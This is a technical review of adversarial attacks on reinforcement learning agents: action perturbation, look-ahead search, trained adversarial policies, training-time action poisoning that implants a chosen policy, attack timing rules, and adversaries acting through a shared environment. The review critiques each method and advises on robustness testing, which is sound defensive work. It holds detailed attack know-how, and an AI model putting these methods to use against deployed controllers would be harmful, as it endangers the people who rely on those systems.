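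The double DQN victim instead crashed at once, which ended the episode before it could collect many more penalties. An adversary that minimises return may therefore cause a long hover rather than a crash, although an engineer would usually consider the crash worse. The window length H affected which failure occurred, so Lee and colleagues suggest adjusting it to control how the victim fails.

In most Bipedal Walker episodes, LAS directed most of the attack at the left hip. Lee and colleagues conclude that LAS can reveal an agent's vulnerable actuators. For PPO victims, the surrogate could also explain the concentration on the left hip.

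### An improbable action is not always a bad one

For continuous control, PPO policies usually output a normal distribution for each motor, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and sample the action from it. The density falls equally on both sides of μ, so a step down its gradient moves the action further from μ, on whichever side it was sampled.

In the earlier example, the car must steer at least 0.2 to the left to clear an obstacle. If its policy's curve is centred at 0.3 to the left, steering of 0.5 and steering of 0.1 are equally improbable, but only 0.1 causes a crash. The adversary pushes the car harmlessly further left if the policy draws 0.31, but towards the obstacle if it draws 0.29. On such a victim, MAS amplifies the policy's own random noise. Many people run a trained policy without the random draw. The action is then exactly μ, where the slope is zero, so the attack does nothing.

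The double DQN victims have a similar problem. Lee and colleagues used Normalized Advantage Functions to make them work with continuous actions. In its standard form, this method represents Q as a smooth hill that is symmetrical around the victim's preferred action, so the slope at the top is zero here too. Lee and colleagues estimated slopes numerically from randomly sampled actions, which lets the attack move off the peak, but the hill is equally high at the same distance on either side. An attacker can therefore use either surrogate to choose which motor to disturb and when, but not which way to push it.

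The bell curve also affects which motor the adversary attacks. The slope for each motor is proportional to (a − μ)/σ². If two motors are each one σ from their centres, and their widths are 0.1 and 0.4, the slopes are in the ratio 10 to 2.5, so the adversary attacks the motor with the narrower curve four times as hard. Policies often learn narrow curves where precision matters, so this may well be the more vulnerable motor, but the slope measures how consistent the policy is, not how much damage an error would do. Perturbing one motor at a time with the same budget and comparing the returns would measure the damage directly.

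A learned estimate of Q without built-in symmetry makes a better surrogate. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to attack a Half-Cheetah policy trained with SAC, an algorithm that learns a Q-function alongside the policy. The attack alters observations, so it traces the slope of Q back through the policy to find the observation that leads to the worst action. An adversary that alters actions can follow the slope of Q with respect to the action directly. PPO doesn't learn a Q-function, but it does learn an estimate of V. With a copy of the environment, an adversary can try several perturbations for one step each and keep the one with the lowest reward + γV(next state).

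Lee and colleagues argue theoretically that the surrogate does not matter much. They treat the gap between surrogate and true return as noise and cite a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, noisy gradient descent ends close to a local minimum of the true objective. One condition is that the noise averages zero and is independent across steps, which they acknowledge is hard to verify.

This condition is also unlikely to hold. A network that overrates a harmful action in some state does so every time, so the error remains after a hundred gradient steps. Even if all the conditions held, a local minimum could be far from the worst perturbation, and an attack that takes only one or a few steps may not reach even the local minimum.

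### How far the look-ahead attack looks ahead

In the printed pseudocode for LAS, the adversary computes a perturbation at each simulated step but then, oddly, moves the copy forward with the victim's *unperturbed* action. The constraints in the printed objectives also make the next state depend on a, not a + δ.

Suppose a robot walks along a ledge with 0.25 metres to spare, and each perturbation can shift it 0.1 metres sideways. Three pushes towards the edge make it fall. But in the simulation the robot stays in the middle of the path for the whole window, so every push looks harmless and nothing in the plan favours pushing the same way three times. Re-planning helps only after a push has actually moved the robot towards the edge, because the next plan then starts with 0.15 metres to spare.

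As printed, the attack looks ahead to decide when to interfere, but it does not predict the combined effect of a series of perturbations. Much of its advantage over MAS could come from timing and larger perturbations, with little from planning. The steering described at the start of the report, where early perturbations set up later harm, would occur only if the surrogate happened to favour it. Lee and colleagues released their code, and anyone who reuses it should check whether the roll-out steps forward with a or with a + δ, because these are different attacks.

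Changing that one line would make the simulated states more realistic, but the adversary would still choose each perturbation from a local gradient. A fuller search could draw, for example, 200 random sequences of perturbations within the budget, run each one in the copy with the victim responding, and keep the sequence with the lowest return. With a ten-step window, this takes 2,000 simulated steps for every real one. The search needs no gradients and can find perturbations that work only in combination.

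### Training an adversary without the weights

An adversary can use the gradients of the victim's network to lower the victim's return, because the network contains information about what is good for its own task. The gradients are little help if the adversary wants the robot to go somewhere in particular. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by training a second policy to steer the victim's. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021 under a slightly different title.

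The method trains the adversary on its own decision problem, with the fixed victim as part of the environment. Training requires a working copy of the victim and the environment, but not the victim's weights or gradients. The adversary must also be able to read the victim's actions and add perturbations to them.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In Point-Goal, a simple robot moves forwards or backwards and turns, and has to reach a randomly placed goal. Car-Goal gives the same job to a robot with two independently driven wheels, which is harder to control. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues added a second goal to each task, chosen by the adversary. At each step, the adversary's reward was

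previous distance to its goal − current distance to its goal − penalty

with a penalty of 1 while the robot was at the victim's own goal and 0 otherwise. Arrival at the adversary's goal earned 1. Leaving the penalty aside, the differences in distance add up to the total progress made, so the adversary gains nothing by moving the robot back and forth.

Victims and adversaries trained with PPO for 5 million steps each. The experiments compared two adversaries with different inputs. The first observed the victim's sensor readings, the victim's action and the distance to the adversary's goal, while the second observed only the action and that distance. Whenever the robot reached either goal, a new pair of goals appeared at least 1.0 apart. The results below are averages over five training seeds, with ten episodes of 1,000 steps per seed.

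| Task | Adversary's inputs | Adversary's goals reached per episode | Victim's goals reached per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | Sensors, action, distance | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Point-Goal | Action, distance | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| Car-Goal | Sensors, action, distance | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Car-Goal | Action, distance | 5.2 | 4.5 |

The adversary with less information did better on both tasks. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues suggest that the action already contains enough information and the sensor readings act as noise in training. An adversary can always ignore extra inputs, so the gap reflects only what PPO learned in 5 million steps. On Point-Goal, two of the five better-informed adversaries learned to steer well, compared with four of the five others. On Car-Goal, one better-informed adversary and two of the others did.

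The averages therefore mix successful adversaries with ones that barely learned. For Car-Goal, the average of 5.2 in the table has a standard deviation of 5.8. Someone who wants to know how badly an adversary could hurt a victim should train several and report the best, because a real attacker would use that one.

The paper gives no limit on the size of the perturbation δ. If the adversary can add a change as large as the full range of the commands, it can cancel the victim's action and substitute its own. The experiment then measures how well the adversary can operate the robot while counteracting the victim's commands. Testing a policy against small faults or limited tampering would require capping the adversary's output at a bound b.

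### Policies that push to the limit

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues trained 15 more pairs of victims and adversaries on Car-Goal to find out why some victims resisted the attack. Adversaries earned the least reward against victims that often sent commands of exactly −1 or 1, the ends of the permitted range.

A likely reason is that an adversary able to shift a command by up to 1 can turn 0.2 into −0.8 and reverse the robot, but can only reduce a command of 1 to 0. The victim also observes the true state after each perturbation, so it can correct its course at the next step, and full commands let it correct strongly. Earlier work on observation attacks had suggested instead that smooth policies are more robust. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues also warn that switching motors between their extremes wears out real machines.

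They then tried to train resistance into the victims. Training a new victim and a new adversary together failed, and so did training a new victim against a finished adversary. They suspect that attacks from a strong adversary leave a beginner with too few good episodes to learn from. Fine-tuning worked better. They took trained victims that the attack had beaten and continued their training under attack. With goals at least 1.0 apart, the averages per episode changed as follows:

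| | Adversary's goals, under attack | Victim's goals, under attack | Victim's goals, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.6 | 0.8 | 11.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 5.7 | 5.5 | 9.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the robot reached the adversary's goals under attack almost as often as it reached its own goals without an attack. Fine-tuning cut the adversary's successes by almost half, but it also reduced the victims' performance in the absence of an attack by about a fifth.

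"Almost half" describes few of the individual victims well. Three of the five became robust and two did not, and the 5.7 has a standard deviation of 4.7. The three that improved also sent extreme commands far more often than before. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues then trained new adversaries against all five fine-tuned victims, which is the right check because a victim can learn to beat one opponent and still lose to the next. The new adversaries made little progress against the three robust victims and succeeded against the other two.

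### Searching the actions with a tree

*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents another black-box attack, LCBT (Lower Confidence Bound Tree). The paper compares LCBT with LAS and with the trained adversary, but LCBT has a different aim, which is to teach the victim a policy of the attacker's choosing by interfering *while the victim is learning*. The interference changes the victim's weights, so the bad behaviour remains after it stops.

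The adversary picks a target policy and a tolerance. Whenever the learner's action differs from the target's by more than that tolerance, the adversary replaces it with the worst action it can find. The learner gets poor results when it departs from the target, so it learns the target as the best policy available. The attack requires a target that is better than the worst possible policy, because otherwise the adversary would have nothing worse to substitute.

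An adversary that knows the environment exactly can calculate the worst action. LCBT has to estimate it from the states, actions and rewards it observes. It divides the states into M cells and arranges the actions in a tree. The root stands for the whole range of actions, its two branches for half of the range each, and so on down. From past episodes the adversary estimates the return that follows a representative action from each part. It then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty:

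lower bound = estimated return − allowance for few samples − allowance for the size of the state cell − allowance for the width of the action range

At each attack, the adversary starts at the root and follows the branch with the lower bound until it reaches a leaf. Rarely tried parts of the range have large allowances and therefore low bounds, so the adversary explores them. Once it has sampled a part enough that the part's width causes more uncertainty than the limited number of samples, it splits that part in two. The tree becomes finest around the actions that are worst for the agent.

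Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, had used the same kind of bound to search for the worst action. Luo and colleagues added the tree because Liu and Lai's method cannot handle continuous actions.

They prove that the share of altered actions shrinks towards zero as training goes on, provided that the victim's algorithm learns efficiently even when its environment keeps changing. In their first experiment, a slider moves along a rail and the tolerance covers about 6 per cent of the range of actions. After training under attack, PPO and DDPG (an older algorithm for continuous control) chose actions within the tolerance at least 98.6 per cent of the time. In a second task, where a vehicle moves on a plane, TD3 matched the target in about 99 per cent of cases and DDPG in only 71 to 73 per cent.

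Luo and colleagues also tested a five-dimensional version of the vehicle task, but all three environments are small, and the method scales badly with dimension. They used 81 state cells for the plane, nine along each axis. Nine per axis in five dimensions would make 59,049 cells, and the exploration term in the cost bound grows in proportion to the number of cells, M. A simulated walker has many more than five dimensions.

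### Attacks since 2025

Researchers still often cite the two attacks by Lee and colleagues. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes LAS as the more effective of the two. *ASGARD* (2026), which presents a defence for drones whose command data has been altered by an intruder, notes that the evidence for both attacks comes from simulation.

The strongest recent attack on continuous actions in this report is still the one Nie and colleagues used to drive the Ant's return below zero. Its Q-function assumes that the worst interference will continue, so a single gradient reflects the harm that later perturbations could do. LAS tries to account for this harm by simulation instead of learning. The attack requires a second Q-function, which Nie and colleagues learn while training the victim.

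Other recent work alters observations. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a sequence model to generate altered inputs that depend on earlier ones, and reports better results than older methods on a set of continuous control tasks. Two of those older methods, which concentrate their attacks on critical moments, did worse mainly because they did not identify those moments reliably. LAS also has to identify critical moments whenever it concentrates its budget.

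### Choosing an attack

| Attack | Access required | Main cost | Suitable aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS | Weights, and preferably a learned Q-function | One or a few gradients per step | Low return, with a limit on each step |
| LAS, or a search over sequences | As for MAS, plus a simulator; a search can do without gradients | From a few to thousands of simulated steps per real step | Low return, with a total budget |
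| Trained adversarial policy | A copy of the victim to query | Millions of steps of training | A chosen outcome, or low return without the weights |
| LCBT | The victim's training run | Interference throughout training | Implanting a policy |

A developer who owns the policy usually has the access these attacks need, and MAS with a learned Q-function is a sensible start because it takes minutes to run. If reward drops only slightly, the developer should check that the attack used its whole budget and that its surrogate distinguishes one direction from the other before trying attacks that need more compute.

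In the experiments of Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, training the adversary took as many steps as training the victim. On a real robot that acts 20 times a second, 5 million steps would take almost three days nonstop, so in practice this attack needs a simulator too. The researchers also expect the adversary to lose its effect if the developer retrains the victim substantially, so a team that updates its policy every week would have to retrain the adversary every week. A trained adversary is still the natural choice for a targeted attack, because the victim's Q-function may contain nothing about the outcome the adversary wants.

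## Attacking discrete actions

When the victim picks from a short list of actions, the adversary can only replace its choice with another action. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the distance between two discrete actions as 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Under this definition, a size limit like the one Nie and colleagues use would either forbid every change or allow them all. MAS and LAS don't work here either, because they rely on gradients and small steps. The adversary must instead choose which steps to attack and which action to substitute, usually within a budget of K replacements per episode.

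### Which action to substitute

When there are few actions, the adversary can compare them all, and the natural substitute is the one with the lowest Q^π(s, a). If this is the adversary's last replacement, no other substitute does more harm. If the adversary will interfere again later, Q^π overestimates the agent's return, and the adversary should compare the actions by reward + γW(next state, replacements left).

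In practice, the adversary often has only the victim's own estimate of Q, which is least reliable for the bad actions the adversary wants to force. Late in training, a DQN victim takes its preferred action almost every time. If it still picks at random on 5 per cent of steps and has six actions, it tries any particular bad action on less than 1 per cent of its visits to a state. It has even less experience of the states that follow. The network extrapolates from what it has seen, so the action with the lowest estimate may be one the victim has rarely tried rather than the worst one.

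The estimates can also be too high. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the victim will choose well from the next state on. If the victim would choose badly there, the true Q^π is lower than the estimate, and the adversary overlooks a good opportunity to attack.

Victims trained with PPO or A3C, an older method that also trains a policy network directly, have no Q-values, so attackers usually substitute the least probable action. When two actions both have probabilities near zero, their relative probabilities are weak evidence of which is worse.

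A tester with a simulator doesn't need the estimates. The tester can save the state, force each action in turn, let the victim continue from there, and average each action's returns over several runs. With six actions and 20 runs per action, this takes 120 runs per state, which is too slow for every step of an episode but fast enough to check a sample of the states an attack selected.

### When to strike

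An episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose the steps to attack, so the adversary needs a shortcut. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a rule they call the strategically-timed attack. At each step the adversary computes

c(s) = probability of the most preferred action − probability of the least preferred action

and strikes only if c(s) is at least some threshold β. For A3C victims, it reads the probabilities from the policy. For DQN victims, it converts the Q-values with a softmax, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T controls how sharply the softmax favours the best action, and Lin and colleagues set it to 1.

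| Q-values | Probabilities | c(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 5, 3, 0 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.01 | 0.87 |

A threshold of 0.5 selects only the second state, where the victim loses 5 points if the third action replaces the first. In the first state, the victim loses at most 0.2 points from any replacement.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking at 25 per cent of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking at every step. In their Pong example, an attack as the ball arrived made the paddle move down instead of up and miss, while an attack when the ball was far away had no effect on the reward.

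The result does not show how much the timing contributed, because the rule was not compared with strikes at a random 25 per cent of steps. Scores can also hit a floor. A Pong player cannot do worse than lose 21-0, so once an attack causes that, further strikes cannot lower the score.

Whether the gap exceeds the threshold also depends on details that have little to do with danger. If all rewards in the first state's task were ten times larger, the Q-values would be 50, 49 and 48 and the gap would be 0.58, which is above the threshold. Duplicate actions shrink the gap. Pong agents, for example, choose among six joystick actions although the paddle only moves up and down, so some actions do the same thing. If every action in the second state had a duplicate, the gap would halve to 0.43 and the adversary would not strike. The difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in that state is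 5 with or without duplicates. This makes it a better measure for DQN victims, although its threshold still has to suit the scale of the rewards.

### Urgent decisions and lasting damage

A large gap means that a lot depends on the next action, but the victim may still recover from a bad one. In Pong, a wrong move as the ball arrives loses a point, and the victim then plays the next rally as well as before.

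The gap in Q between actions can also be small at a step where the choice of action matters. With γ = 0.95, a loss of 100 points a hundred steps away lowers Q by only about 0.6 now, so there may be almost no gap at the step that makes a distant crash unavoidable. Once the crash is unavoidable, every action is equally bad and the gap disappears.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of mismatch in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The timing rule tended to select steps on straight road. The agent was earning more reward there, so it strongly preferred one action even though the moment was not critical. Their own attack tended to select steps on the approach to a corner, where the car was unstable and easy to crash.

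*Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun, 2022) describes an older rule by Kos and Song for attacking when the estimated value of the state is high. The victim has a lot to lose in such a state, but the value doesn't show whether a single action could cause that loss.

### A grid with one replacement

In a small problem, the adversary can calculate the best moment to attack exactly. Suppose a robot starts at the top left of this grid and can move up, down or right. Moving into a wall leaves it where it is.

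| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Start | | | Goal |
| Bottom row | | Mud | | Pit |

The victim loses 1 point for every move, another 4 for entering the mud, and another 10 for falling into the pit. It gains 10 for reaching the goal. The pit and the goal end the episode, and rewards are not discounted. The victim always moves right along the top row. From the first or second square of the bottom row, it moves back up. From the third, which it never visited in training, it moves right and falls into the pit. Without an attack, it reaches the goal in three moves and scores 7 points.

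The adversary may replace one action. Backward induction works from the last decision back to the first. For each square, it compares the victim's remaining return if the adversary attacks now with the victim's return if the adversary waits.

| Square | Strike now (move down) | Wait | Better for the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, column 3 | −1 − 11 = −12 | 9 | Strike |
| Top, column 2 | −5 + 7 = 2 | −1 − 12 = −13 | Wait |
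| Top, column 1 | −1 + 6 = 5 | −1 − 13 = −14 | Wait |

In column 3, the victim loses 1 point by moving down and then 11 more by walking into the pit. The adversary should therefore let two moves pass and attack in column 3, which leaves the victim with a total of −14.

A greedy adversary, which maximizes the victim's immediate loss, attacks in column 2 because the victim loses 4 points as soon as it enters the mud. The victim then leaves the mud and finishes with 1 point. The adversary doesn't wait for column 3 because the replacement move there immediately loses the victim no more points than an ordinary move.

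The timing rule does no better. In the first square, the Q-values are 7, 6 and 5, so the gap is 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, the adversary uses its only replacement there and the victim still collects 5 points. With a threshold of 0.7, it waits until the mud, where the gap is 0.73. Suppose the victim has wrongly learned that column 4 of the bottom row is a safe way to the goal. Its Q-value for moving down in column 3 is then 7 instead of −12, which makes the gap there 0.58 again, so no threshold would single out that square. Correcting the Q-value would hardly help, because the softmax gap is about 0.73 whether the victim would lose 21 points or 6.

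When chance affects which states the victim reaches, the adversary has to compare the loss from striking now with the expected loss from striking later. Suppose a strike now would take 1 point from the victim and a strike in a later state would take 5. If the victim reaches that state 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.5 points, so the adversary should strike now. At 30 per cent, waiting is worth 1.5 points, so it should wait. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, ranks states for attack by the same product, the probability of reaching a state times the value gap there.

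Backward induction needs a table entry for every combination of state and remaining budget. Atari games have far too many states for that, so attackers simulate a few steps ahead or train an adversary.

### Leading the victim to a chosen state

The second attack by Lin and colleagues, the *enchanting attack*, is targeted. The adversary picks a state and tries to bring the victim there in H steps.

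1. It trains a network to predict future game images from recent images and a sequence of actions.
2. It draws 2,000 random sequences of H actions and predicts where each one leads.
3. It keeps the 400 whose final images are closest to the target image, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this several times.
4. It makes the victim take the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the state that results.

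Lin and colleagues chose targets they knew were reachable by saving a game, playing H random actions and using the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved game and ran the attack. For targets less than 40 steps away, it succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the images harder to predict. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the victim would have ended up equally close to the target without the attack. This omission matters most for small H, when the game has had little time to change.

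*Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) replaced the target state with a reward chosen by the adversary. Unlike a single target image, a reward can specify a continuing behaviour. They trained a network to alter the images received by a victim agent playing Pong so that the agent kept hitting the ball to the middle fifth of the opponent's side.

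### Critical points and antagonists

Sun and colleagues wanted to do the same damage in far fewer steps. In their *critical point attack*, the adversary also trains a model to predict the next state. At each step, it simulates every possible sequence of N replaced actions, then lets the simulated victim choose its own actions. It compares the predicted state M steps ahead with the one an undisturbed victim would have reached, using a task-specific measure of danger, such as distance from the centre of the road in TORCS. The adversary attacks if the difference exceeds a threshold.

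Unlike the printed version of LAS, the simulation uses the replaced actions, so it captures how several replacements combine. The number of possible sequences limits N. With six actions, there are 36 sequences of two replacements but 7,776 of five. The attack's use of the absolute difference in danger needs fixing before reuse, because a replacement that steered a drifting car back to the middle of the road would also count as damage.

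Their *antagonist attack* does not need a measure of danger. It uses a network trained on the negative of the victim's reward. At each step, the network outputs a probability of attacking and a substitute action. If the probability exceeds 0.5 and the adversary has replacements left, the substitute replaces the victim's action. The number of replacements left is not an input to the network, so the network cannot become more selective as they run out.

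The table gives the number of attacked steps that Sun and colleagues needed for a successful attack.

| Task | Timing rule | Critical point | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not reported |

In TORCS, attacking a single step usually made the car collide or lose control, whereas the timing rule had to attack a fifth of the steps in a 400-step episode to do the same. On four MuJoCo tasks, the antagonist greatly reduced the reward by attacking one step on Hopper, two on Inverted Pendulum, three on Walker and five on Half-Cheetah.

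The Pong and Breakout counts refer to one missed ball. The timing rule attacked six steps in Pong, or 9 per cent of the total, which implies a stretch of about 67 steps, roughly one rally. Lin and colleagues' 25 per cent covers whole episodes, so the two figures measure different things. The counts also leave out the large amount of training behind the critical point attack, whose prediction model was trained on about 20 million frames.

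### From altered observations to altered actions

Strictly speaking, all of these attacks perturb observations rather than actions. The adversary chooses the action it wants the victim to take, then alters the image or sensor readings until the policy picks that action.

An observation attack's choice of which steps to attack and which actions to substitute can also be used to replace actions directly. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) proves that, for a fixed deterministic victim, finding the best actions to induce also yields the best observation attack. An adversary that replaces actions directly doesn't need to search for a misleading image. It can also substitute actions that no sufficiently small change to the image would produce, so its best attack is at least as damaging as the best observation attack with the same number of attacked steps.

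The enchanting attack changes more when the adversary can replace actions directly. Lin and colleagues plan as if the adversary had complete control of the victim's actions, then use misleading images to approximate that control. An adversary that can replace every action plays the game itself, so the attack tests the victim only if the number of replacements is limited. The planner then has to simulate how the victim will act between replacements.

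On continuous tasks such as TORCS and Hopper, the attacks of Sun and colleagues can substitute any command in the permitted range. Their results show the effect one completely wrong command can have, which may be far greater than that of a small δ.

Researchers usually compare a direct attack with random interference. Two more runs help show how much of the attack's strength comes from its choice of steps and how much from its choice of substitute actions. One uses random substitutes at the adversary's chosen steps, and the other uses the worst substitutes at random steps. In all of these runs, researchers should count the policy's decisions rather than the game's frames, because Atari agents commonly repeat each chosen action for several frames (four in the Pong experiments of Tretschk and colleagues). It also helps to count how many substitutes had a different effect from the nominal action,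 since swapping a joystick action for its duplicate uses up the attack budget without changing the game.

### Removing actions

Few recent attacks replace the discrete actions of a single trained victim agent. Newer attacks on Atari agents, such as *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, still perturb the agent's observations, while *UNIDOOR* (2025) replaces actions during training to implant a backdoor.

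In Kujur's study, the closest recent one, the adversary removes an action from the list of legal moves before the victim chooses. The victim then takes the best remaining action. In a chase on a five-by-five grid, the prey's average reward was 0.70 without interference. Always removing "up" left it at 0.71, because the prey found another route. Removing actions at random lowered it to 0.04, and an adversary that learned which action to remove in each position lowered it to −0.58.

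The state in which the adversary interferes matters as much as the action. In Leduc, a simplified poker game, Kujur compared a learned adversary with one that removed actions in the same number of randomly chosen situations. The victim averaged −2.32 per hand against the learned adversary and −1.03 against the random one, compared with 0.05 without interference.

Most of these figures come from victims that kept learning during the attack, as did their opponents. When the adversary removed actions only after training, the Leduc victim averaged −0.58, which is the relevant figure for a victim with fixed weights.

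Kujur also compared removal with replacement in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with two actions. The victim averaged −1.01 under learned removal and −0.24 under learned replacement. This does not show that removal is stronger in general, because with only two actions, a replacing adversary that sees the victim's choice can force either move by swapping when needed, and so can do anything a removing adversary can. The difference probably comes from learning. If the adversary swaps every action, a victim that is still learning, unlike one with fixed weights, can discover that choosing the opposite of what it wants works.

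Ranking situations by probability times value gap worked only slightly better than chance in Kuhn poker. With three situations to attack, the ranking gave −0.29, compared with −0.22 for the learned adversary and −0.19 for random choice, and the error margins overlap. With four, random removal did more harm than the learned adversary, at −0.41 against −0.28. Kujur notes that the ranking depends on the victim's estimated Q-values, and that an attack in one situation changes the values and probabilities of later ones. The ranking doesn't account for these changes because it treats each situation separately.

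### Altering one member of a team

Researchers have studied direct replacement more in teams of agents. As with a single victim, an adversary that controls one member can treat the others as part of its environment if their policies are fixed. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) uses this to prove that a worst-case adversary exists. That adversary needs memory if it observes only part of the state.

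Teammates can compensate for one member's mistakes, so an attack that ignores this may look weaker than it should. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) introduces an attack that targets the agents that come to help. In a StarCraft II battle, for example, the adversary first replaces the action of one randomly chosen unit. Over the next few steps, it instead replaces the actions of the units that would normally respond by healing or guarding that unit.

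The adversary predicts which units will respond by calculating how each one's Q-values would have to shift to make up for the initial loss, and picks the units whose preferences would change most. It uses a network that predicts the team's next states to time the first attack, favouring moments when the whole series of replacements would lower the team's Q-value most.

For each attacked unit, the adversary substitutes the action that minimises the team's joint Q-value, with the other units' actions held fixed. Yuan and colleagues had earlier minimised the unit's own Q-value. For victims trained with QMIX, a common method for teams, both rules give the same action, because the joint value in QMIX never falls when an individual value rises. The joint value still helps the adversary decide when to attack, since it estimates how much the whole team would lose.

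The budget counts attacked steps, not replaced actions. Two attacks, each with three follow-up steps, use 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 steps. If the adversary attacks two units at each follow-up step, it can replace up to 2 × (1 + 3 × 2) = 14 actions. A single-unit attack with the same budget replaces at most 8, so a fair comparison should also match the number of replaced actions.

Two papers also interfere with agents' observations. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks observations and actions together, so measuring the effect of replaced actions alone would require a separate run with clean observations. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) manipulates the observations of compromised agents to push them towards chosen actions, and its attack accounts for how their teammates are expected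 to compensate. In its driving task, six agents cross an intersection. As the attack's average harm to the team rose, the uncompromised agents changed their actions more sharply from one step to the next, which suggests that they were compensating more.

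## Attacking through another agent in the same environment

An adversary with no access to the victim's commands or sensors can still steer the victim if the two share an environment. A goalkeeper, another driver or a Go player changes the victim's next state just by moving. The victim's nominal action reaches the environment unchanged and its observations are accurate, so checking the motors and sensors would not reveal the attack. The rules of the game, rather than a budget b, limit what the adversary can do.

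### Turning a game into a single-agent problem

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the procedure that later work builds on. As in the attacks on a victim's commands, the fixed victim becomes part of the adversary's environment, so the game reduces to a problem with one learning agent. Here, though, the adversary acts only through its own body or pieces. The attack has four steps:

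1. Freeze the victim's weights.
2. Put the victim in the game with an untrained opponent.
3. Reward the opponent at the end of each episode, positively for a win and negatively for a loss or a draw.
4. Train the opponent with a standard algorithm (PPO in these experiments), repeat with several seeds and keep the best result.

The adversary needs a copy of the victim to play against, but not its weights or gradients.

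A fixed victim is easier to beat than a skilled one that adapts, as a penalty shoot-out shows. Suppose a kicker shoots left 70 per cent of the time, and the goalkeeper saves every shot if they guess the correct side. A goalkeeper who always dives left saves 70 per cent of the shots without any skill at reading kickers. If the kicker shot each way half the time, no goalkeeper could save more than 50 per cent. The difference of 20 percentage points is the kicker's *exploitability*, which is how much more the kicker loses to the worst-case opponent than perfect play would lose. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

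### Robots that win lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that Bansal and colleagues had trained and released for four games between simulated robots.

| Game | How to win | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | The kicker must score. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, if it has stayed near the goal. | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner must reach the finish line. Otherwise the blocker wins. | 1 |
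| Sumo Humans | Stay standing until the opponent has fallen. | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged robots. | 4 |

Each robot senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. These figures exclude the search for good training settings, in which Gleave and colleagues tried 100 random combinations on two of the games.

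In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 per cent of episodes, compared with 47 per cent for the normal blocker. It never stood up but collapsed into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without the two touching. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either, yet it won more often against the median victim than the best normal goalkeeper did.

In Sumo Humans a robot that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of episodes, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of episodes against the other two victims, less than ordinary opponents did. It did badly in Sumo Ants.

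Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of what it observes. The opponent's joint positions account for 24 of the numbers the victim observes in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple than a two-legged one, so either factor could explain the difference in vulnerability between the two games.

### A victim that cannot see its opponent

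The prone blocker could have won by getting in the runner's way or by disrupting the runner's policy through the runner's observations. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a constant, typical starting position, then had it play the same opponents again.

| Opponent in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
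|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Seeing the opponent helps the runner against a normal blocker, but against the adversary the runner does far better when its view of the opponent is masked. The adversary's body was therefore hardly an obstacle, and nearly all the harm came through the runner's observations. This makes the attack similar to an observation perturbation, except that everything the victim sees is true. The situation was also winnable, because the masked runner, the same robot with the same weights, reached the line 99 per cent of the time.

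The test is easy to run and worth copying wherever the tester can isolate the part of the observation that describes the other agent. If the victim still loses with that part masked, this suggests physical interference or a real disadvantage in the game.

### Random and lifeless opponents

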